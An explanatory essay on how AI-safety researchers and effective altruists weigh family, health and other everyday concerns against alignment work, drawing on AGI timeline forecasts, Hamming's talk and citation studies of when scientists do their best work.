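# Everyday concerns and the priority of AI alignment work in effective altruism

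## Why everyday life became a question for people in AI safety

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI safety is the wider field, which also includes tests for dangerous abilities, government policy, and the organisations that fund, train and employ people in the field. Many who work in AI safety believe it affects whether humanity survives, perhaps within a few years. They also have children, rent, back pain, old friends and news on their phones. They disagree about how much time and attention these things should get when the work seems so important, and they argue about it mostly in terms taken from effective altruism.

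Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and do what helps others most with limited time and money. They do only a small part of the world's work on global health or animal welfare, but according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up so early. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with strong ties to EA and the main funder of Transformer, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that deal with the arrival of very powerful AI. The field is small and sits mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some researchers there live with, date and talk online to almost no one but other researchers, so the line between their work and the rest of their lives is already blurred.

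### How effective altruists rank problems

An effective altruist choosing a problem asks how much harm it does (its scale), how little money and labour already go to it (its neglectedness), and how much progress extra work would make (its tractability). Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, multiplies the three, so a problem ten times as big as another and ten times as neglected counts as a hundred times as pressing if the two are equally tractable.

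Health is the clearest example. By Todd's figures, Britain's health service and many US agencies are willing to spend over $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell has identified charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, or 0.3% of that. Todd uses this ratio to suggest that a year of work at an organisation like the Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country.

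The same reasoning leads to AI. Todd estimates that about 1,000 people research alignment and control (keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they have the wrong aims), while companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more powerful. With 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation. Todd therefore thinks work on AI risk is plausibly another hundred times as valuable as work on global health.

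That last factor of a hundred is much less certain than the first. Researchers can count deaths from malaria before and after a programme, but nobody can observe how much one person's year of research changed the odds of extinction. Todd concedes that progress is much harder to see in AI than in global health, and that people in the field disagree radically about what needs doing.

Still, anyone who accepts even a rough version of the ranking will start to see their own time differently. Todd concludes that the choice of problem can easily matter more than how many hours a person gives to it. Someone already working in alignment could take comfort from this. Working 60 hours a week instead of 40 multiplies output by one and a half at most, which is small compared with a factor of a hundred, so they have already made the more important decision and can go home at six. But the same factor applies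 to the extra 20 hours, which would do a hundred times as much good as the same hours in another job. On that reading, going home at six means giving up a lot of good.

### Eighty thousand hours

Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to give free career advice along these lines. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. Todd told the podcast host Russ Roberts (2026), in *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count*, that choosing how to use those hours is "the biggest decision you'll ever make", especially for one's effect on the world.

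The sum counts only working hours. Someone awake for sixteen hours a day has about 234,000 waking hours in 40 years, and a full career takes roughly a third of them. The rest includes evenings, weekends and holidays. 80,000 Hours never asked for all of this time, and its staff write that they too have "many priorities in life besides impact". The sum is also based on a career lasting 40 years. 80,000 Hours now tells readers that AI could shorten the average career, by automating most jobs or through a global catastrophe, and says it wants to help people use their time well even if they have only 40,000 or 20,000 hours left.

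### From one cause among several to the main one

EA prioritised other causes before AI. The founders of 80,000 Hours began with global health, after seeing data showing that some treatments achieve far more per dollar than others. They then turned to factory farming, and later to future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything and will exist only if civilisation survives. That concern led them to focus on engineered pandemics and AI. They ranked AI first in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

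For nearly a decade, 80,000 Hours continued to advise people about other problems as well. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its new effort would go to the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do. It would do little or no research on careers in other areas. The staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and wanted to influence the transition before laws and norms were settled. They added that even people trying to maximise their impact should not all work on AI, because skills and circumstances differ.

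The wider membership has moved the same way, but less far. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which had about 1,850 responses, 35% called AI risks a top priority for the movement's resources and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, which had been well ahead of every other cause in the first survey in 2015. The people most involved in EA rated AI higher than the rest did, but even they would give only about 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, which concern the far future and global catastrophes and include AI. Calling EA an AI movement therefore describes some of its best-known organisations much better than it describes its members.

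Some people who came to AI through EA now describe themselves simply as working on AI safety. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, reports that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses, and that some people deep in AI safety treat EA as a "legacy movement". In their view, EA found the key problem about ten years before everyone else, but its tools for comparing problems are no longer needed. MacAskill disagrees. He wants EA to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including questions that AI safety mostly leaves alone, such as the moral status of AI systems and the danger of a small group using AI to seize power. He also denies that he switched from EA to AI, saying he is doing what EA's principles recommend in a changed world. Others in the movement fear that people who stop asking which problem matters most will gradually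 forget why they chose AI safety.

The kind of commitment changed along with the label. Early EA commitments were largely about money, and many staff at 80,000 Hours and hundreds of its readers pledged at least 10% of their income. Someone who gives 10% can keep the rest and stop thinking about it. AI safety mostly needs people's working lives, and there is no customary share of their attention that counts as enough.

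### What counts as an everyday concern

Everyday concerns are near-term personal matters outside work, such as family, money, health, friendships, hobbies and following the news. Some are duties, some are pleasures, and some are problems nobody chooses, like a sick parent or a broken boiler. They can take up hours of a person's time and also distract them while they work.

The boundary between everyday concerns and alignment work is not always clear. Reading about a new model is arguably work for an alignment researcher, though repeatedly refreshing the same story arguably is not. A friend may also be a collaborator. Savings can look like a distraction from the mission, but they can also allow someone to leave a bad job.

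Everyday concerns raise a question about one person's life. A better-known dispute in AI is described in similar words but is about which of the world's problems deserve effort: harms AI already does, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, or catastrophes it might cause later. People on either side of that dispute face the personal question. Someone who works on biased hiring software also has to decide what to do when her son has a fever on the morning of a deadline. The question is more pressing for people who fear a catastrophe soon, because of what they think is at stake and how little time they think is left.

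### Timelines in late 2026

People in the field call their estimates of how long until AI transforms the world "timelines". In late 2026 these are short, though they vary a lot, and forecasters are not all predicting the same event.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has one of the shorter timelines. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) on 16 November 2026, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means systems much better than humans at almost everything. He put the risk of AI taking over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to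 three years.

Other forecasters leave more room for a longer wait. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead forecast a narrower milestone, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without it. Halstead gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That leaves a 20% chance that even this milestone, which falls short of AGI, is more than eight years away. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) thought AI could plausibly take over AI research entirely by 2028, but saw a very real chance that progress would be slower and stretch into the mid-2030s. One of his reasons is that nobody knows how far training on tasks with clear right answers carries over to messy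 work. In one example of such work, an AI managing a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them.

The recent record of forecasts gives some reason to lean towards the shorter estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, Todd included, had expected too little. The main exception was company leaders, who expected slightly too much. What they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Multiplying Hassabis's forecast by the same factor of one to three, which is a loose use of it, gives a range of two to nine years.

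Even nine years is short compared with a 40-year career. Hassabis's forecast leaves two to three years, or 4,000 to 6,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. Six months away from work takes up 1,000 working hours, which is a little over 1% of a full career but between a sixth and a quarter of the time left on his forecast.

People usually settle such conflicts by taking turns: they care for small children now and work long hours later, or do a few years of well-paid work before the important work. Short AGI timelines also undermine this approach, because there may be too little time left for the second turn. MacAskill gives the example of a student of 20 who joins a university group in 2025 and needs three years of preparation before contributing anything to AI safety. The student starts in 2028 at best, which leaves a few years of useful work on MacAskill's middle estimate of when AGI arrives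 and almost none on shorter estimates. The same pressure affects how people see parts of the job itself. Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. People who see writing up their own results as a luxury can easily see two weeks with their parents the same way.

A person's work may still count after AGI arrives, contrary to what this arithmetic assumes. 80,000 Hours believes that many careers will stay relevant well past that point. Someone who takes Christiano's 10% seriously has a reason to hurry back to the office, but also has the same reason to have dinner with the people they love, because time for both may be short.

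The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask his colleagues why they were not working on the most important problems in their field, and people in AI safety now ask themselves a harsher version of that question. The argument is that someone who could do important alignment work may miss the chance to make the most important contribution of their career if they let everyday concerns take up much of their time and attention during these years. The opposing view is that an ordinary life takes little time and attention from the work, makes up for much of what it takes, and is worth keeping even when it does not.

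## The argument that distraction can cost a career its best work

Richard Hamming worked at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, from 1946 to 1976 and is best known for error-correcting codes, which let a machine repair garbled data. In his talk *You and Your Research* (1986), he tried to explain why so many able scientists never do anything important.

Hamming's famous question came from lunchtime conversations at Bell Labs. He ate with the physicists until promotions and a Nobel Prize took away the best of them, then moved to the chemistry table and asked what the important problems in chemistry were. A week or so later he asked the chemists which of these they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was unimportant and unlikely to lead anywhere. After that he had to find somewhere else to eat. In the autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told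 him he had thought about the question all summer. McCall had not changed his research, but he soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again.

Hamming thought the question had led to the man's later success. But this is a single case, the man carried on with the same research, and someone who is bothered by a rude question for a whole summer may have been likely to do well anyway.

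The talk also contains the best-known version of the idea that small differences in effort add up. Hamming complained to his boss, Bode, that the statistician John Tukey was younger than he was and knew far more. Bode replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for as long. Hamming took this to mean that knowledge grows like compound interest, so that of two equally able people, the one who works 10% more will produce more than twice as much. He worked harder for some years. He said he did not like to admit it in front of his wife, but he "did sort of neglect her sometimes", and he told the audience that people have to neglect things to get what they want done. He had the beginnings of ulcers for most of his time at Bell Labs, and his health improved after he left.

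Hamming thought that attention mattered as well as hours. He believed that good ideas come from the subconscious, which works on whatever fills a person's day, so someone with an important problem should let nothing else take the centre of their attention. He said that people who work during the day and then go home and do other things produce plenty of good work, but seldom the kind that wins prizes. His other habit was much less demanding. From Friday lunchtime onwards, he would discuss only "great thoughts", such as how computers would change science. This took about 10% of his working week and none of his evenings.

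### From the lunch table to the workshop

Rationalists, a community that grew up around the forum LessWrong and overlaps heavily with EA, adopted the question and broadened it. Hamming had asked chemists about chemistry, but the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on thinking and decision-making, asked people to name the biggest problems in their lives, which could include a relationship or a mortgage, and to say why they were not tackling them. *The Hamming Question*, a reference post on LessWrong, quotes Vika Krakovna's account of a weekend at which twelve CFAR alumni asked one another the question. In one version, the question was what would have stopped Krakovna if she had made no major impact on the world in five years. On the last day, people took turns in the middle of a circle while everyone else guessed what was holding them back.

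A commenter on the post thinks it is a mistake to extend the argument from science to the rest of life. If all the scientists in a field work on one problem, the neglected problems can usually wait, but in the rest of life someone still has to do the less important things because they are necessary. Alignment fits this contrast awkwardly, because its problems may not be able to wait if timelines are short, and caring for a two-year-old can't wait either. Other commenters point out good reasons not to work on the most important problem, such as diminishing returns when many people already work on it, or being much better at something else.

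John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, turned the question back towards research in *Research Hamming Questions*, a set of timed written exercises. He asks, for instance, where a field lacks a way to measure something, or where people keep trying desperate ideas and getting nowhere. One reader worked through the exercises for alignment and wrote that the field does not know what agents are or what alignment means. Another recalled that Hamming called a problem important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out time travel and antigravity, however valuable they might be. Alignment might not qualify by that test. Someone replied that the test does not quite suit a field still looking for its basic concepts, where people learn by trying problems that would be easy if they understood what was going on. That seems fair, but it also means that some of the extra hours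 will go into attempts that were never going to work.

### What the claim needs

Everyday distraction can keep someone from making the most important contribution of their career, and that loss can matter to the world as much as people fear, only if several things are true. The stakes must be very large, and contributions must be so unequal that one piece of work can outweigh years of other work. Attention must be the scarce input, so that a researcher cannot make up elsewhere for what they lose to a sick child or a news feed. It must also be true that nobody else would have done the lost work in time.

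The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic case for enormous stakes in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). A civilisation that spread through the nearby galaxies could support so many people that, on a utilitarian count, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Todd counts a million future generations on Earth alone, assuming one per century for 100 million years. A catastrophe that killed everyone would prevent all of them, whereas one that killed 99% of people might not.

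Many people refuse to count lives that may never exist, but they can still accept that the stakes are huge, because 8 billion people are alive now. It is harder to work out what those stakes imply for how one person should spend a week. A career that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of those lives in expectation, so losing a tenth of its effect means saving 800 fewer. If the career is spent on an approach that could never have worked, losing a tenth of it saves no fewer lives. Researchers rarely know which kind of career they have. High stakes also magnify any damage that overwork does to the research, so they aren't enough to settle whether a researcher should spend another hour at the desk or an evening at home.

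### How unequal contributions are

The best data come from citations. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues began with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They selected the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. Only 5% of these physicists wrote a paper that received 200 or more citations in that time. The counts roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. With the spread in these data, the top 1% of papers would receive about 10% of all citations, and the top 10% about 40%.

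To explain the pattern, Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's impact as a product, *c* = *Q* × *p*. Here *p* is the potential of the project, which every scientist draws from the same distribution, and *Q* is how much a particular scientist makes of any given project. *Q* differs a lot between scientists. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had values of 1.5, 3.3 and 10. But *p* varies more. On the logarithmic scale its variance is 0.93, compared with 0.21 for *Q*, so about four fifths of the variation between papers comes from the luck of the project.

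Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that *Q*, which looks like talent, may be something else. He simulated scientists who have no talent and copy references from one another's papers, more readily when the cited author is already well known. Each run had 1,000 scientists writing 25 papers each. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most cited papers, which would happen about 0.2% of the time by pure chance. Simkin also found a mistake in one of the curves that Sinatra and colleagues used for comparison. When he drew it correctly for his simulated scientists, the model with *Q* still fitted better than pure luck, but by much less.

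A more important objection here is that citations are a poor guide to importance. Simkin found six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on it. Contributions are certainly unequal, but nobody knows how unequal they are in alignment when measured by their effect on how AI turns out. They could easily be more unequal than citations.

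### Whether attention is what runs short

Bode's compound interest is the strongest reason to think that small distractions do a lot of harm, but the effect is large only if skill grows enormously over a career. If skill grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to hours worked, working 10% more doubles a person's final skill only when the ordinary hours would have multiplied it about a thousandfold, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The most successful physicists in the 2016 data almost tripled their yearly output of papers over a career. If skill grew threefold, the extra 10% of hours would make it about 12% higher at the end. *Q*, the number that seems closest to skill, hardly changed over most careers. Nothing here suggests anything close to a doubling, though an hour lost early may still matter more than it seems to at the time. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, models it as an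 hour taken from the end of a career, when the researcher knows most.

Hamming's other evidence comes from watching great scientists, including Feynman, Fermi and Bethe at Los Alamos and later Shannon and Tukey at Bell Labs. He told his audience that the struggle was worth it, but admitted that this came from "a biased sample", because he had never dared to ask people who had not done great work. His advice about how to work has the same bias, since people who neglected their families for 30 years and discovered nothing are not invited to give talks about it.

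A few of these missing people appear briefly in the talk. Hamming had good friends at Bell Labs who worked at least as hard as he did but accomplished less, which he attributed to misapplied effort. He had also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors shut got more done in the short term, but ten years later tended to be working on slightly the wrong problems. Those who kept their doors open were constantly interrupted but more often did something important. He could not say which was the cause and which the effect. Still, the observation is odd in a talk that people cite as a warning against distraction.

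Li, Livan and Righi (2025) provide better support for guarding attention in *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers*. They scored a paper's disruptiveness by roughly how often later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Among 27,641 computer scientists and 34,526 physicists with long careers, a scientist's most disruptive year was more disruptive when it followed a long period of focus with few publications. This suggests that a distracted researcher could keep publishing steadily and still never write the most important paper they were capable of.

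However, Li and colleagues could not observe focus, so they estimated effort by dividing the years since a researcher's previous publication by the number of papers that followed. This measure does not distinguish two years spent on a single hard problem from two years spent mostly looking after a newborn.

### Who else would have done it

Hamming said that when somebody makes a discovery, there are usually ten people ready to make it, and the credit goes to whoever gets there first. He had shared an office with Shannon while he worked on coding theory and Shannon worked on information theory, and he found it suspicious that both came out of the same place at the same time. He also repeated a story he could not vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had the data that would have revealed nuclear fission but were too busy building equipment to analyse them. Researchers in Europe discovered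 fission instead.

Missing the discovery of fission would have been the loss of a lifetime for the physicists at Berkeley, but the world got fission anyway. Readers of *The Hamming Question* disagree about whether Hamming meant professional success or effect on the world, and the size of the loss depends on which he meant. Someone who wants their name on a result loses the credit by coming second. An effective altruist is supposed to care about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, so if a colleague has the same idea eight months later, the loss is only the eight-month delay.

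Eight months could matter a great deal if AGI is two years away. Alignment also has fewer people than physics who could take over someone else's work. Its roughly 1,000 researchers are spread over many approaches, so some lines of work may have only two or three people who could continue them, and an unusual idea may have nobody. The claim is therefore most plausible for people pursuing unusual ideas to which they are especially suited. It is weaker for someone working on a popular topic at a large company, whose colleagues will probably run the same experiment within months.

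### When a scientist's best work comes

If scientists did their best work at a predictable age, they could protect those years and relax in the others. Hamming thought that physicists and mathematicians peak early, partly because success then puts them on committees. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by finding where each physicist's most cited paper fell in the sequence of their publications. They then shuffled the citation counts among each person's own papers, without changing the dates, and compared the shuffled careers with the real ones.

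Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was as likely to be their first as their last or any other. Most physicists published it within their first 20 years, but the number of papers they wrote each year fully explained that. The impact of their papers did not rise before the most cited one or stay higher after it. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule and found it in six other disciplines. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which shares an author with the physics study, reports the same rule in creative work such as film and music.

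On this evidence, each paper is roughly a chance at important work, and some people have better odds than others. A parent with a new baby loses the chances from the papers they would otherwise have written that year, and it makes little difference whether they are 29 or 44.

Later work has complicated the rule. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles from three decades and found that quality falls steadily over a career. The fall is easy to miss because weaker authors stop publishing sooner, leaving the stronger ones in the older group. The physicists in the 2016 study had all kept publishing, and they made up a little over 1% of the original list. The shuffling gives some protection against this bias because it compares each person only with themselves, and the rule also held when Sinatra and colleagues relaxed their criteria. But people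 who left physics after their work declined early have few papers in the data or none. If Yu and colleagues are right, a researcher loses better work to a distracted year at 30 than to one at 50.

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, found another kind of exception to the random rule. They followed 12,611 US academics from five years before tenure to five years after. The academics' most cited paper from this period tended to come before tenure, while the random rule still held in comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure track. Apparently a deadline that decides someone's career can make their most cited work come earlier. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do their best work in the next three years by trying harder. But some of the effect may come from choosing safer projects before tenure, since the same academics did more novel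 work afterward and produced fewer highly cited papers with it.

The most important complication is that good papers cluster. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied the careers of 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They judged artworks by auction price, films by audience ratings and papers by citations over ten years. As before, each person's best work fell at a random point in their career, as did their second and third best, but these works fell near one another. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as chance would predict.

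Liu and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person's work rises above its baseline level for a while and then drops back. When they fitted the model to the data, 90% of scientists had at least one of these hot streaks, and about two thirds of those had only one. The streaks lasted a median of 4.8 years, around a fifth of a career, and began at random points. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) checked this reasoning by simulating 100,000 careers with a hot streak and 100,000 without, and the clustering appeared only in those with one.

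Scientists publish no more papers than usual during a hot streak, and *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) found no detectable change in grants or funding around the start of one. Citations take years to arrive. So a researcher would have a hard time recognizing a streak in time to postpone a distraction such as a kitchen renovation.

### What losing a tenth of the papers costs

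Suppose a researcher would have written 100 papers, but everyday concerns prevent ten of them at random. (Whether losing 10% of someone's attention loses 10% of their papers is a separate question.) The best paper has a 10% chance of being among the ten. If it is, the second best still has about a 90% chance of being written, in which case the world loses only the difference in value between the two.

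The size of the gap depends on how unequal the papers are. Suppose their values follow a power law, so the chance that a paper is worth more than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*. A smaller exponent *a* means more extreme differences. The best of *N* papers is typically worth about the value that one paper in *N* exceeds. Setting *N*/*x*^*a* equal to 1 gives *x* = *N*^(1/*a*). The average value of the best paper grows the same way if *a* is greater than 1.

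With *a* = 2, cutting *N* by 10% multiplies the expected best by the square root of 0.9, or 0.95, a loss of about 5%. The same result can be reached by adding up a 90% chance of keeping the best paper, a 9% chance of falling back on the second best, which is worth half as much on average, and a small chance of losing both. With *a* = 1.5, the second best is worth only a third as much as the best, and the loss is about 7%. Total output falls by 10% in both cases. As *a* approaches 1, the loss of the best work approaches 10% but never exceeds it. A random loss of papers therefore reduces a career's expected best work by a smaller percentage than its total output, which is close to the opposite of the claim.

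Real citations make the loss look smaller still. Sinatra and colleagues calculated that a physicist with a low *Q* who writes 100 papers can expect about 30 citations for the best one, and that writing twice as many adds seven. For a physicist with a *Q* of 10, the best paper gets about 250, and doubling the number of papers adds a little over 50. Doubling therefore raises the best paper's citations by 20 to 25%, which suggests that losing a tenth of the papers would lower them by around 3%. *And, not or*, a study of quantity and quality in publishing, supports treating papers as random draws. Scrambling the citations among each author's papers, which breaks any real link between how much people write and how well, gave nearly the same results as the true records.

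A hot streak changes the calculation because it gives papers unequal chances of being the best. Suppose that *a* is 2, and that 20 of the 100 papers belong to a streak and are worth, on average, three times as much as the others.

| Where the ten lost papers fall | Chance that the best is among them | Fall in the expected best | Fall in total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the career | 10% | 5% | 10% |
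| All outside the streak | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| All inside the streak | 35% | 19% | 21% |

So a bad year during a streak can do a lot of damage. A researcher who loses their best paper may also lose their second best, since it probably belonged to the same streak. But most years fall outside the streak. If the ten papers are consecutive and the gap comes at a random point in the career, the expected best falls by a little under 6% on average, barely more than without a streak, though the damage from any one distraction is much less predictable.

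The expected loss from time away is larger if there is a short critical period, the years before transformative AI in which safety work is thought to matter most. Someone who writes four papers a year writes 160 over 40 years. Six months away from work removes two of them, which lowers the expected best by about 0.6% with *a* = 2. If only the next three years count, the same six months remove two papers out of twelve, and the expected best falls by about 9%, or 11% with *a* = 1.5. The loss is about fourteen times as large entirely because of the forecast that the work will stop mattering in three years, since the person, the absence and the spread of good and bad papers are the same.

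## What an hour of alignment work is worth, and when

Counting lost papers doesn't account for people getting better at their jobs. Mark Xu thinks people early in their careers undervalue their time. He thinks it is a mistake to treat an afternoon lost today as unimportant because the work it displaces would have been much worse than what the researcher will do in five years.

### The last hour of a career

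Many of Xu's friends put a dollar value on an hour of their time. Someone who values an hour at $50 will pay up to $50 to save one, and will do an hour of otherwise pointless work for $50. One's current wage is the natural choice, but it leaves out the experience a job provides, which may be worth more than the money to someone starting out.

Let *w*(*n*) be the value of an hour's work by someone who already has *n* hours of experience. A person who has *n* hours behind them now, and will stop at *N*, can expect to produce

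*w*(*n*) + *w*(*n* + 1) + … + *w*(*N*).

Now suppose a friend saves them an hour's trip to the post office and they spend the hour working. They produce *w*(*n*) in that hour. They also start the next hour with one more hour of experience, so it is worth *w*(*n* + 1) instead of *w*(*n*), and the same goes for every hour until they retire. The new total is the old one plus *w*(*N* + 1), which is practically the same as *w*(*N*). So an hour saved today is worth as much as an hour at the end of their career, when they know the most.

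Xu's example is a trader who earns $100 an hour now and expects to earn $1,000 an hour after 20,000 more hours, or ten years. The trader should be willing to pay up to $1,000 to save an hour today, even though working that hour leaves them $900 down for now. Since money today can earn interest, Xu discounts the $1,000 over ten years at 7% and gets about $500. That is a little low, because the trader receives the first $100 at once and the rest as slightly higher pay over the ten years. If pay rises evenly, discounting each part from when it arrives gives about $750.

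The same reasoning applies to lost time. Someone who burns out for a year in a 40-year career has a 39-year career, and the year they lose is the last one, when they would have had 39 years of experience. Xu calls this a disaster, and thinks people also underestimate what they lose by taking holidays. Without discounting, it makes no difference when the burnout happens, because burning out at 28 or at 55 removes the same final year.

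All of this depends on *w* continuing to rise. If it stays flat, an hour saved today is worth today's wage, and if it falls late in life, as the quality of biomedical papers seems to, the hour is worth less. The physicists' publication records show no increase comparable to the trader's tenfold raise.

### When the work has to be done by a certain date

Xu makes an exception for his own field. He thinks most of the valuable alignment work will happen in roughly the ten years before transformative AI, regardless of when he retires. A year saved today would then give him an extra year of experience to use during that decade, but would not lengthen the decade. Time saved during the decade would be worth far more.

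When Xu wrote this, he put transformative AI at about 2055, following a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, so the decade that mattered most began in 2045. Cotra had moved her median estimate from 2050 to 2040 by 2022, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his own median and 2030 as Daniel Kokotajlo's. If the decade ends in 2030, nearly seven years of it have passed.

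A small example shows how much the choice of date matters. Suppose a researcher will work 2,000 hours a year for three more years, and the value of each hour rises evenly from 1 to 2 over those 6,000 hours. Each hour of practice then adds 1/6,000 to the value of every later hour.

If all three years count equally, an extra hour now produces 1 unit of work immediately and adds 1/6,000 of a unit to each of the 6,000 hours that follow, for a total of 2 units. An extra hour halfway through produces 1.5 units immediately and 0.5 later, which is also 2.

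If only the last year counts, an extra hour now produces nothing directly. It only makes the 2,000 hours in the final year slightly better, which is worth 2,000 × 1/6,000, or about 0.33. An extra hour in the final year is still worth 2. The table adds two less extreme cases.

| Which years count | Extra hour in year 1 | Extra hour in year 2 | Extra hour in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
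| Only the last | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |
| All, but the last counts double | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4 |
| All, but the first counts double | 3.33 | 2 | 2 |

### Leave, rest, training and cleaners

Suppose this researcher wants six months off. If all years count equally, the leave reduces their output over the three years by 21%, whenever they take it. That is more than the one-sixth of their time it takes up, because the hours lost are in effect the last and best ones. If only the final year counts, leave in the first two years reduces the output that counts by 9%, and leave in the final year reduces it by 52%. Someone who expects a decisive year and knows roughly when it will come should schedule an operation or a long trip well before it.

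Rest follows the same pattern. If only the final year counts, an hour of rest now gives up work worth 0.33, so it is worthwhile if it protects even ten minutes of good work in that year. If all years count equally, it has to protect a full hour. A researcher who skips sleep for two years to be ready for the third is therefore probably making a mistake.

Training is also worth more before the important years than during them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Todd argued that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost time in four or five years, so it makes sense even for someone with only five years left. That is slightly optimistic. A year of training followed by four years at 1.2 times the productivity produces 4.8 years of work at the current rate, against 5 without the training, so breaking even takes six years, including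 the year of training. With three years left, a full year of training has to raise productivity by 50%. A three-month course has to raise it by only 9%, which seems much easier. If only the final year counts, any training that beats learning on the job is worth doing, as long as it ends before that year starts.

The amount worth paying to save time changes too. Suppose the researcher takes home $75 an hour and that this is a fair measure of what their work is worth today. If all years count equally, they should pay up to $150 to save an hour at any point in the three years. If only the final year counts, they should pay up to $25 now and $150 in the final year. A cleaner who charges $40 an hour is therefore well worth hiring in the first case, but in the second the researcher should clean their own flat for two years and save the money for the third.

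These are upper limits, because the researcher has to turn the saved hour into good work, which gets harder as the working day gets longer. Some chores are also worth something in themselves. Xu points out that a person may enjoy assembling furniture or learn something useful from it.

Xu also concludes that rich altruists could do a lot of good by giving or lending money to young ones who are short of it, since a young person's time is worth more than their salary suggests. He jokes that this is a suspicious conclusion for a young altruist. The conclusion is weaker under his exception for alignment. If the important decade is still far off, an hour saved for a 22-year-old adds only a little to the skills they will use later, and the money might do more good if it were saved until that decade begins.

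### Not knowing which year matters

Planning to rest first and sprint later requires knowing which year will be important. Suppose the researcher believes that only one of the three years will matter and that each is equally likely to be that year. An extra hour then has an expected value of 0.67 in any of them. The researcher has no reason to save effort for the end and should work at the same pace throughout, as they would if all three years counted equally.

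Real forecasts are much vaguer than that. Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because experts disagree and most are unsure themselves. The most likely single year in Kokotajlo's forecast is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that AI matches top human experts at nearly everything by then, and a 10% chance that it takes until after 2050. Ord's own 80% range is three to 100 years.

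A researcher with a forecast like that cannot prepare only for 2028, or put off a hip replacement until the race is over. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence. He thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes within five years, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He once thought there was no time left to write another, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

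Ord lists a PhD, a new organisation and a change of career among the slow projects that may still be worth starting. He also concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should spend less time following the daily news about AI, because the longer the wait might be, the less it matters which company is ahead this week. But he does not think anyone can relax, saying that "we don't know if that race is a sprint or a marathon".

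### Work that is worth more early

In the example, an hour of work affects the future only by making the researcher better. But some work also influences what other people do. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) explains why the same hour of work might be worth more early or late. When Ord wrote it, the median expert in one survey put human-level AI at 2040.

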